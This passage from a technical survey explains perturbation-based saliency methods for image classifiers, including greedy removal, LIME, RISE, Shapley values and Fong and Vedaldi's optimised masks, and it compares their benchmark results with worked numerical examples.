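Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made each removal depend on the earlier ones. They divided a photograph into segments and repeatedly removed whichever remaining segment lowered the score least, until the classifier got the picture wrong. The segments left are roughly the minimum the network needs to classify the picture correctly.

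Their network learned to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and bookshops, without being given object labels. On photographs in which people had outlined every object by hand, the reduced pictures of bedrooms kept the bed in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. Those of bookshops kept a bookcase in 96% of cases, and those of art galleries kept paintings in 81%. These percentages are better evidence that the network had learned to use objects than a few heat maps would be, because they come from many images.

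In the example with two dogs, the method removes the background first, because doing so doesn't lower the classifier's score. It then removes one dog, which lowers the score by 0.02. Removing the other would lower it by a further 0.88, so that dog stays. The result correctly shows that one dog is enough, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier ignored the other. Which dog remains may depend on a difference in the third decimal place of the score. Covert and colleagues warn that methods which select a set of features are liable to keep only one from a correlated group.

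The search also takes many model runs. Ranking $n$ segments means trying $n$ of them, then $n - 1$, and so on, which comes to 2,080 trials for 64 segments. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, count about 4,080 runs per image for a current greedy search over 64 regions, or roughly two per trial. Their version works in the other direction, starting from an empty picture and adding whichever region raises the score most at each step.

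A greedy search can miss regions that help only in combination. Gu and colleagues therefore begin with a random search, TRACE. It samples masks that keep exactly $k$ regions and makes the regions in the best-scoring masks more likely to be sampled in the next round. The greedy search then starts from the best mask found. They measured the average score as regions return to the picture in ranked order. For correctly classified images and a large CLIP model, trained on captioned pictures, this average rose from 0.843 to 0.868. The search maximises almost the same quantity as this test measures, so the gain is mainly evidence of better searching.

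The size of the regions also mattered, and no single size seems to suit every classifier. On a convolutional CLIP model, starting from pairs of coarse regions raised the average from 0.668 to 0.704, while starting from fine regions raised it only to 0.685. On an ordinary ResNet-101, starting from coarse regions gave no improvement and starting from fine regions gave a small one.

### LIME: a linear model fitted to random removals

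LIME also starts by cutting the picture into segments, here superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Covert and colleagues write its linear fit to the scores after random removals as

$$\min_{b_0, \dots, b_d} \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Big)^2 + \Omega(b),$$

where $S$ is a set of visible superpixels, $v(S)$ the score when only those are visible, and $\pi(S)$ a weight that usually favours images close to the original. The term $\Omega$ penalises large coefficients, often in a way that sets small ones to zero. The coefficient $b_i$ is the importance of superpixel $i$.

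For the two dogs, with equal weights and no penalty, each dog gets a coefficient of 0.45, so both now show up despite being redundant. But the linear model fits badly. It predicts 0.265 with no dogs, 0.715 with one and 1.165 with both, which is impossible for a probability. A linear model can't represent a case where either dog is enough. The heat map doesn't show this poor fit, but the fitted model's errors do, and checking them doesn't require running the classifier again.

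The weights matter just as much. If the image with both dogs hidden counts for a tenth as much as the others because it is far from the original, each coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.15. In the extreme case, where only images with at most one superpixel hidden count, each falls to 0.02 and LIME becomes single-region occlusion.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dropped both the superpixels and the linear model. They define the importance of pixel $u$ as the average score over all random masks $M$ that keep it:

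$$R(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x \odot M) \,\big|\, M(u) = 1\big] \approx \frac{\sum_{j} M_j(u)\, f_c(M_j \odot x)}{N \bar{M}}$$

The second form weights each of $N$ masks by the classifier's score for the masked image, then divides by the average mask value $\bar{M}$ to correct for how often each pixel is visible.

To make a mask, RISE sets each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 1 or 0 with equal probability, then enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, which softens the edges. It cuts out a 224-pixel square at a random offset, so the cells fall in a different place each time. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because tiny scattered changes can affect the score as an adversarial attack would. Independent masking would also allow far too many possible masks to sample well.

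Suppose the masks hide or keep each dog whole. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the score is 0.95 with both dogs visible, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. The average score is 0.94 over the masks that keep a given dog and 0.715 over all masks, which is also the value of every background pixel. Both dogs are now 0.225 above the background. Nearly all of that difference comes from the masks that hide both dogs, which the sliding patch never does.

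A background pixel gets 0.715 rather than zero because RISE doesn't subtract the average score for masks that hide the pixel. Only the differences between pixels within a map are meaningful, and stretching a heat map to the full colour range can make trivial differences look large.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet by removing pixels in the order each map ranks them (deletion) or restoring them (insertion), and averaging the score along the way. For comparison they included Grad-CAM, which weights the network's last feature maps by their gradients. For a ResNet-50:

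| Method | Runs per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, 64 pixels, stride 8 | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also led on the older network VGG16, using 4,000 masks, though its deletion score of 0.098 was barely better than LIME's 0.101. Some of RISE's lead may come from running the network far more times than the other black-box methods did, and from setting masked pixels to zero, as the deletion test also does.

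The maps can still help find mistakes. In a photograph of several sheep, the classifier gave some of its score to "cow", and RISE traced this to the one black sheep.

### Shapley values

These methods give the same dog 0.02, 0.15 or 0.45 because they average over different situations. Covert and colleagues show how they fit together by treating the regions as players in a cooperative game, where $v(S)$ is what a set of players achieves together. A region's contribution to a set is how much the score rises when it joins. Covering one patch measures

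$$v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } i),$$

the region's contribution when everything else is already present. For a redundant region, that is exactly when it contributes least.

The Shapley value averages the contribution over every order in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

In either of the two possible orders, the first dog added raises the score by 0.88 and the second by 0.02, so each dog's average is 0.45. These two values sum to 0.90, the full difference between 0.95 and 0.05. Shapley values always sum to the full difference, while single-patch drops generally don't (here they sum to 0.04).

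With the right weights, LIME can reproduce the other methods. Equal weights and no penalty give Banzhaf values, which average a region's contribution equally over all sets of the other regions. A particular choice of unequal weights gives Shapley values. RISE computes only part of a Banzhaf value, the average score with the region visible, and doesn't subtract the average score with it hidden. With only two dogs, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal.

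| What the method computes | Each dog | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when one region is covered | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rise when one region is shown alone | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.45 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.94 | 0.715 |

Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, but it can be the same for classifiers that use the evidence differently. Suppose a second classifier scores 0.05 with no dogs, 0.50 with one and 0.95 with two. Each dog now supplies half the evidence, and each again gets a Shapley value of 0.45. The first two rows of the table distinguish the classifiers, because the second classifier would have 0.45 in both. Covering each region alone and then showing each region alone takes only two runs per region, while exact Shapley values take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of regions.

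All of this also depends on how $v(S)$ is defined when regions are missing. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling the gaps with reference values and averaging over contents that fit the visible regions give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not. The game-theoretic guarantees apply once someone has chosen how to fill the gaps, but they don't justify that choice.

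### Patch size, stride and number of masks

A patch much smaller than the object leaves so much of it visible that the score barely changes. A large patch produces bigger drops but spreads them over a wider area, and it adds more artificial content to the image. The stride mainly determines how detailed the map is and how many times the model has to run. Reducing the stride from 8 to 4 pixels increases the number of runs from 625 to 2,401.

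Zhou and colleagues used a much finer setting for a different purpose, to find which part of the picture drives a single unit inside the network. They slid 11-pixel patches of random content across each photograph in steps of 3 pixels, which produced about 5,000 images per photograph. Units in the last pooling layer can in principle receive input from an area 195 pixels wide, but the measured area averaged 72 pixels.

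The usual stride of 8 has a drawback on a vision transformer with 16-pixel tokens, because only 169 of the 625 patch positions line up with token boundaries. A stride of 16 uses exactly those 169 positions.

Cell size matters for random masks in the same way that patch size does. Suppose each dog fills four cells and the classifier needs only one visible cell to recognise it. A mask then hides both dogs only once in 256 times, and their lead over the background shrinks from 0.225 to about 0.005. With blocky masks, the random error of RISE's formula is about 0.09 for 100 masks and 0.015 for 4,000. An error of 0.015 is small compared with a lead of 0.225 but three times as large as a lead of 0.005, so the map would show mostly noise. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that actually kept it, instead of the expected number, cuts the error in this case to about 0.001. Larger cells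 would also help.

Petsiuk and colleagues show failures of this kind, in which RISE finds the important features but leaves noise across the background, and say they are most likely with objects of varying sizes. Their average scores barely changed across three runs (a standard deviation of 0.0005 for deletion on the ResNet-50), but an average over thousands of images can stay steady even if individual maps vary between runs.

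A quick way to check a random method is to build one map from half the masks and another from the other half. If their top regions differ, there are too few masks. A sliding patch gives the same map every time, so checking it requires changing the patch size or the starting position of the grid. With either method, one can also cover the highest-ranked region and see whether the score falls, though it won't fall if the region is redundant, meaning that other parts of the image provide the same evidence.

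Disagreement between two methods is weaker evidence of a fault. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected, since two methods can both be right when one reports 0.02 and the other 0.45 for the same dog.

### Results on convolutional networks and transformers

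In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of their tests, the pointing game, measures how often the highest point of a map falls inside a box around the object. A random point does so 61% of the time, because the objects are large and central.

| Network | Sliding patch | LIME | RISE | Grad-CAM |
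|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a reduced grid) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S (local and global attention) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 (part convolutional) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
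| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

On ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, the sliding patch and RISE score only between 0.66 and 0.78, not far above chance, and Grad-CAM does better. On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM falls to chance or close to it, while the methods that only cover parts of the picture still find the object most of the time. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the methods that need more computation bring little practical gain, but their EfficientViT results are the exception.

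The pointing game measures whether a map highlights the object, which may not be what the classifier used. A map that correctly marked the road as the reason for the label "car" would lose points. The benchmark also takes absolute values before scoring, so a region that counts against the class is treated the same as one that supports it. With only eight networks, its statistical tests could not distinguish between the sliding patch, LIME and RISE on the pointing game.

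RISE's maps were more stable than LIME's. Under slight changes to the image, their average sensitivity was 0.19 to 0.44, against 1.27 to 3.18 for LIME (lower is more stable). LIME may be less stable because a small change can alter how the image is divided into superpixels. But RISE's maps were also nearly flat, so they had little in them to change. Their concentration was 0.02 to 0.04, against 0.76 to 0.90 for LIME.

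RISE took 0.67 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 and the sliding patch 11, compared with about 0.03 for Grad-CAM. These times depend on the benchmark's settings as much as on the methods, since RISE with 4,000 masks would have been slower than a sliding patch with 625 positions.

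## Searching for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the prediction

The method Fong and Vedaldi published in 2017 uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the shape of the blurred region, looking for the smallest one that sharply lowers the score. Sliding patches and random masks instead test shapes chosen in advance. In a photograph of a flute, blurring the region Fong and Vedaldi's method found lowered the "flute" score from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

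### Explanations as testable rules

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond to certain inputs. Their simplest example concerns a classifier $f$ that returns +1 for a robin and −1 for anything else:

$$Q_1:\quad x \text{ shows a robin} \iff f(x) = +1$$

Few such rules hold for every image, but one can measure how often they fail. The error of a rule $Q$ is

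$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[1 - \delta_Q],$$

where $\delta_Q$ is 1 if the rule holds for an image and 0 if it doesn't, and the average runs over images. For $Q_1$ this is the classifier's ordinary error rate, so the rule is useless to anyone who already knows what the classifier is for.

Other rules are more informative. One could claim that $f$ gives the same answer when a picture is rotated by any angle up to $\theta$. A claim about 30 degrees includes the claim about 10 degrees, so the best rule has the largest angle at which the error stays low. Looking for an explanation then becomes a standard learning problem:

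$$\text{minimise over } Q:\quad (\text{average error of } Q) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(Q)$$

The average runs over a sample of images, and $\mathcal{R}$ is lower for simple, informative rules. In the rotation example, $\mathcal{R}$ would be $-\theta$.

A saliency map corresponds to a local rule, which covers only altered versions of one picture. For gradient maps, the rule describes how the classifier responds to tiny changes of any kind. Fong and Vedaldi wanted a rule that describes how it responds when a region is removed. For the flute, the rule would be that blurring the marked area brings the score close to zero, and that no smaller area does.

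Running the classifier once on the blurred image shows whether the score drops, but this is a weak test because the search chose the region to make it drop. A better test, which Fong and Vedaldi also ran, is to alter the region in ways the search never tried. It is much harder to check that no smaller region would have the same effect, since a search that improves a mask step by step can miss a smaller one.

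### The deletion and preservation games

The deletion game minimises the objective that appeared earlier beside the attacker's:

$$\lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the photograph $x_0$ with the mask applied. The first term adds $\lambda$ to the objective for each blurred pixel, so blurring one more pixel lowers the objective only if it reduces the score $f_c$ by more than $\lambda$.

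The preservation game charges for what it keeps, and subtracts the score because it wants a high one:

$$\lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

The deletion and preservation games can select very different regions. In the earlier example with two dogs, the score was 0.95 with both visible, 0.93 with one and 0.05 with neither, so the deletion game has to blur both dogs, while the preservation game keeps only one. Because the deletion game can blur separate regions at the same time, it finds the redundant evidence that a sliding patch misses.

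In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi compare masks from the deletion and preservation games and judge the deletion masks better by eye. They suggest this is because most pictures contain some evidence for the class that a mask can remove, but if the score is already low, it may be hard to raise it by hiding parts of the picture without creating artefacts. A few of the preservation searches were also numerically unstable.

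The choice of replacement can also favour deletion. Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tried both tasks on 50 photographs of birds with the inpainter DeepFill. When they removed the bird, DeepFill filled the hole with plausible background, but when they kept only the bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background it generated.

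Solving either game exactly is infeasible. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, write the deletion game as a choice of which features to remove, and note that an exact solution requires examining every subset. A mask of 28 by 28 cells has $2^{784}$ subsets, or about $10^{236}$. Fong and Vedaldi instead let the mask take values between 0 and 1, so that they can search using the objective's gradient. This requires access to the network's gradients, so although they describe the classifier as a black box, their search does not work on one that returns only scores.

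### The algorithm as run

The objective that Fong and Vedaldi actually minimised has two additions, which are there to keep the search away from adversarial masks:

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M)\big)\Big]$$

The middle term penalises total variation. It takes the difference between each mask value and its neighbours, raises it to the power $\beta$ and adds up the results. The last term is the average score over small random shifts $\tau$ of the photograph, known as jitter. $M$ is an enlarged copy of the small mask $m$. The default settings are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$, and the search runs as follows:

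1. Blur the photograph inside a centred circle, trying radii of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 175 pixels. Start from the smallest circle that suppresses the score by 99%, or from a fully blurred picture if none does. Soften the circle's edge and shrink it to 28 by 28 cells.
2. Enlarge the mask eightfold, to 224 by 224 pixels, and smooth it with a Gaussian of 5 pixels.
3. Shift the photograph by a random 0 to 3 pixels, apply the enlarged mask and run the classifier.
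4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the 784 mask values, and update them with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value. The learning rate is 0.1. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, for 300 updates in all.

The 99% in step 1 refers to a normalised score,

$$p' = \frac{p - p_b}{p_0 - p_b},$$

where $p$ is the score of the masked picture, $p_0$ that of the original and $p_b$ that of the fully blurred one. It is 1 for the intact picture and 0 for the fully blurred one. (Fong and Vedaldi print the numerator as $p - p_0$, which would run from 0 to −1 and does not match their graphs.)

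Normalising the score hides cases where blurring fails to destroy the prediction. Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the same 10-pixel Gaussian, and a ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average score of 0.32. If blurring a whole photograph only lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.32, no mask can destroy the prediction, and a mask that suppresses the normalised score by 99% still leaves a real score of 0.326.

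Fong and Vedaldi also tried starting from random values and from masks set uniformly to 0, 0.5 or 1, and found that the circle worked best. The two dogs show why the starting mask matters. Suppose each dog fills 40 cells and each blurred cell adds a penalty of 0.001. Blurring one dog lowers the score by only 0.02 but adds a penalty of 0.04, so a search that starts from the intact picture may never blur either dog. Blurring both lowers the score by 0.90 and adds a penalty of 0.08. If the search starts with a circle that hides both dogs, it doesn't have to pass through the stage where the penalty outweighs the drop in score.

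### One image, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A dog's face fills 40 of the 784 cells and its body 100. The "dog" score depends on the mask value $a$ over the face and $b$ over the body:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(4 - 6a - 2b)}$$

The intact picture scores 0.982. Blurring the body lowers the score to 0.881, blurring the face to 0.119, and blurring both to 0.018. The starting circle covers the whole dog and 60 cells of background.

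Let $\lambda_1$ be 0.001, with no smoothness penalty or jitter. Each step moves every mask value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the objective, as Adam does on its first step.

| Step | Face | Body | Background in circle | Score | Area penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.152 | 0.184 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.161 |
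| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.137 |

The background is fully restored, because this saves area and doesn't affect the score. The face stays blurred because restoring a tenth of it would save 0.004 in area but raise the score by at least 0.01. Restoration of the body stops at about 0.6, where another step would save 0.010 in area but raise the score by 0.012.

The half-blurred body is an artefact of allowing intermediate values. Blurring the whole dog would give a total of 0.158 and blurring the face alone 0.159, and half-blurring the body gives a better total than either. A reader who sees the body in a pale colour on the heat map might think it matters about half as much as the face, but its shade depends on both the classifier and the penalty for blurring a cell.

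Changing that price changes the explanation:

| $\lambda_1$ | Cheapest mask | Score | Area penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Face and body removed | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | Face removed, body at 0.56 | 0.053 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | Face removed | 0.119 | 0.400 |
| 0.03 | Nothing removed | 0.982 | 0 |

All four masks are correct answers to the deletion game for the same picture and classifier. Partly for this reason, the follow-up paper, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), fixes the mask's area instead of penalizing it.

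At the default settings, the smoothness penalty influences the result more than the area penalty does. For a sharp-edged square of 8 by 8 removed cells, the area penalty is 0.0064. The smoothness penalty is 0.32, because the square's outline separates 32 pairs of neighbouring cells and each full jump from 0 to 1 adds 0.01. The smoothness penalty cubes each difference, so a gradual edge with four steps of 0.25 adds a sixteenth as much as one full jump, which is why the masks come out as soft blobs.

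### The spoon and the jar

Fong and Vedaldi used the masks both to detect attacked images and to look for cases where a classifier relies on the wrong thing. In a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. To check this, they blurred a box over each object. The score fell from 0.610 to 0.351 when they blurred the jar, and to 0.015 when they blurred the spoon instead.

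They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. They looked at some of the pictures and this seemed true, but they give no count. The jar also mattered, since blurring it removed over 40% of the score. Even so, the example makes a good case for masks that can be tested directly. The mask suggested an unexpected cause, and a plain rectangular blur, with none of the mask's fine structure, confirmed it. The same kind of check worked on the truck, where blurring a box placed using the mask lowered the score from 0.717 to 0.018, while blurring the box over the bumper had raised it.

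The masks can also be informative when the classifier is wrong. GoogLeNet recognised only 4 of the 50 validation photographs of sunglasses, yet the masks for the "sunglasses" score covered the glasses in most of the 50. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the network had learned reasonably well what sunglasses look like. A second set of masks, which lowered the scores of the top five classes together, showed what else in the photographs had contributed to the network's predictions.

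For many of these photographs, though, the score was below 0.01, so the search could gain almost nothing by lowering it. At the default penalty per removed cell, eliminating a score of 0.003 would offset the removal of at most 30 cells, before counting the smoothness penalty. The starting circle and the penalties probably influence masks for such low scores more than masks for confident predictions.

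### Simplified masks and smallest boxes

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the masks' effect depended on their exact shape or on the blur. They smoothed each mask further and cut it at a threshold $\alpha$, so that every pixel was either kept or removed. They then applied the simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using blur, flat colour and noise in turn, although the search had used only blur.

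The average normalised score dropped quickly with all three replacements as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.95 and more of the picture was removed. This is decent evidence that the masks don't work only through some delicate pattern, since both the smoothing and the cut would destroy it. It is weaker evidence that the masks mark the right place, because removing more of a picture eventually lowers the score wherever one starts, and the experiment has no comparison with randomly placed regions of the same size.

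A second experiment compared the method with six others, including Grad-CAM, plain gradients and a sliding grey square. Fong and Vedaldi applied a range of thresholds to each saliency map. At each threshold, they drew the tightest box around the remaining region and blurred the photograph inside it. They recorded the smallest box that suppressed the normalised score by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. The method's optimised masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels.

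This was expected, because the search minimises the area of a blur that suppresses GoogLeNet's score, and the test measures the same thing on the same network. The result shows that the search works well enough to beat methods with other aims, even after a box replaces the mask's shape, but not that the smallest region is the best explanation.

### Eyes and feet

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks for animals seemed to cover faces more than legs. They tested this on a part of ImageNet where annotators had marked visible eyes and feet. They kept the classes with at least 10 pictures showing both, which left 3,558 pictures of 76 kinds of animal. They then averaged the mask over a window of 5 by 5 pixels around each marked point. A low average means that the search removed that spot.

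In all 76 classes, the average value was lower at the eyes than at the feet. The size of the difference varied. The value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. Fong and Vedaldi also report averages by group:

| Group | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium-sized mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
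| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

A pattern that holds in all 76 classes is unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports a general claim much better than a few heat maps do. But part of the pattern may come from the method, because the search starts from the centre of the picture and favours compact blobs, while feet are thin and often near the bottom. The test also doesn't single out the eyes, since a blob over the muzzle would usually cover them too. Blurring equal-sized patches over the eyes and the feet and comparing how far the score falls would avoid both problems.

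### Why the smallest region need not outline the object

The deletion game stops adding to a region once the score is low, so it often marks only part of an object. In Fong and Vedaldi's examples, blurring the face was enough to lower the score for a Pekinese dog, and blurring the upper half was enough for a truck. Sometimes the region isn't on the object at all, as with the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi therefore did not expect the method to do well at drawing boxes around objects, but they tested it on this task with about 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

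They turned each map into a box in three ways: by keeping the pixels above a fraction of the map's highest value, the pixels that hold a set share of its total, or the pixels above a multiple of its average. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half the area the two covered together. The comparison includes excitation backprop, which passes a signal for the class back through the network, weighted by the activations in each layer.

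| Method | Cut at share of maximum | Share of total | Multiple of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask, tuned for this test | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Optimised mask, default settings | 48.4% | 46.1% | 46.0% |
| Gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Sliding grey square | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

These are error rates, so lower is better. With the default settings, the mask did worse than the plain gradient in every column. Fong and Vedaldi got the results in the first row by raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.001, lowering $\beta$ to 2 and suppressing the top five classes at once, which made the mask cover more of the object. The tuned masks locate objects better, but they no longer explain a single class's score.

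Agarwal and Nguyen compared the method with others on a ResNet-50, using 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. They started the masks from random values instead of a circle. The optimised masks had a localisation error of 29.4%, against 28.1% for LIME and 41.9% for a sliding grey patch. Drawing the box around the whole picture gave an error of about 39%. LIME also did better on the deletion measure, where lower is better, with 0.136 against 0.165 for the optimised masks and 0.208 for random maps.

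Their own variant dropped both penalties, the jitter, and the fixed number of steps. It starts with nothing removed and, at each step, blurs the two cells with the largest gradients, a rule they took from an adversarial attack, until the score reaches chance. This lowered the localisation error to 24.4% and the deletion measure to 0.153, though LIME still did better on the deletion measure.

### Losing the pointing game to a blurred circle

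The pointing game penalizes partial regions less, because it scores only a map's highest point. In the version from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), that point must lie on an annotated object of the class, not just inside its bounding box. Fong and Vedaldi ran it on about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several kinds of object. A picture is "difficult" if the class fills less than a quarter of it and at least one other class is present.

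| Method | All pictures | Difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Gradient | 36.40% | 28.21% |
| Optimised mask, tuned settings | 37.49% | 30.64% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10% | 30.59% |
| Excitation backprop | 41.78% | 32.73% |
| Blurred circles of random size | 42.31% | 33.87% |
| Sliding grey square | 44.50% | 36.45% |
| Sliding blurred circle | 45.41% | 37.45% |
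| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95% | 41.99% |

Fong and Vedaldi moved a blurred circle, 35 pixels across, to 784 positions over the picture. The circle beat the optimised mask by almost 8 points, although both used the same blur. The mask's poor result therefore comes from the search and its penalties, not from the blur.

Fong and Vedaldi take the two rows with blurred circles as support for their principles, if not for their implementation, but the support is thin. Replacing the grey square with a blurred circle gained less than a point. Fong and Vedaldi used the circles of random size to test whether a small region with a large effect is a good guide to what matters. They took the tenth of the circles that lowered the score most and used the centre of the smallest as the answer, but this did worse than the grey square.

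They noticed that the masks often missed very small objects, and attributed this to the area and smoothness penalties. The mask's coarse resolution adds to the problem. Each cell is 8 pixels wide, and after the smoothing in step 2, removing a single cell removes only about a third of the original at its centre. Removing 97% requires a block of 3 by 3 cells, or 24 by 24 pixels. In nearly one in five pictures, the average object of the labelled class is smaller than that, according to the distribution that Fong and Vedaldi fitted to 8,000 COCO pictures. To erase such an object, the mask has to cover some of its surroundings too, and it incurs the smoothness penalty for a whole outline while covering very little area.

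Clipping also often leaves many cells of the finished mask at exactly 0, so they all tie for the most important point. Fong and Vedaldi averaged over the ties. The optimised mask marks a region that destroys the prediction when all of it is blurred, but it doesn't rank the points inside that region. A sliding circle gives a separate measurement at each position, so its map usually has a clear peak.

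Besides the failures on small objects, the masks for a "vestment" and a "passenger car" covered only a small part of each, and a tuned mask for a picket fence highlighted grass. Some of these masks may accurately show what the classifier used. Checking would require blurring the region in question separately, as with the spoon.

### How much depends on the settings

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) lists having to balance several settings by hand as one of the method's drawbacks. Fong and Vedaldi chose their settings using GoogLeNet. The same values gave broadly similar masks on AlexNet and VGG-16, though GoogLeNet's masks looked slightly better.

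In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure how much the masks change with the settings. They varied the blur radius from 5 to 30 pixels and the number of steps from 10 to 450. On an ordinary ResNet-50, a wider blur made the masks more scattered, and changing the number of steps altered them dramatically. They also objected to starting from a circular mask, because it strongly biases the search towards one kind of explanation. But when they used random starting values, the masks changed with the random seed.

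They averaged the insertion score over all the photographs and measured how much each setting changed that average. Changing the number of steps moved it 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much. As with RISE, the individual masks may have varied even when the average was steady.

When Bansal and colleagues varied the number of steps, the masks for networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks were 1.4 times as consistent as those for ordinary networks. The search also settled within about 10 steps on the adversarially trained networks, whereas the heat map for an ordinary network depends partly on the choice to stop at step 300.

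## Fixing the region's size, training a mask generator, and finding what is sufficient

Later methods avoid tuning Fong and Vedaldi's area penalty for every image by fixing the region's size in advance, training a second network to draw the mask, or adjusting the size limit during the search while preserving some output of the classifier. These methods also differ in the kind of region they look for, and the smallest region that is enough for a prediction can differ greatly from the smallest region whose removal destroys it.

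### Extremal perturbations

A score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit, so a weighted sum of them is hard to interpret. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area and the smoothness and optimise only the classifier's output. For an area $a$, given as a fraction of the image's $n$ pixels, they look for the mask

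$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_u m(u) = a n}{\arg\max}\; S_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of smooth masks, $S_c$ is the logit and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the photograph with everything outside the mask blurred. This is the preservation game with a fixed budget. They then increase the area until the logit reaches a threshold $S_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : S_c(\Phi(x; m_a)) \ge S_0\}$$

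They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation. By definition, no smaller mask in the family reaches the threshold, so a single mask also describes how the classifier responds to all smaller ones. In practice the claim is weaker, because gradient search can miss the best mask and they try only six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image.

The invented dog from the deletion game shows the effect of such a coarse grid of areas. Its face filled 40 of 784 cells and its body 100. The logit started at −4, and keeping the whole face added 6 while keeping the whole body added 2. If keeping part of either adds a proportional amount, the best masks reach a logit of 1.9 at 5% of the image, 2.8 at 10% and 4 at 20%. The intact picture also has a logit of 4, so the method reports 20%, although the dog fills only 18%. Unlike the masks for different penalties, the masks for different areas form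 an ordered series, which shows that the face matters more than the body.

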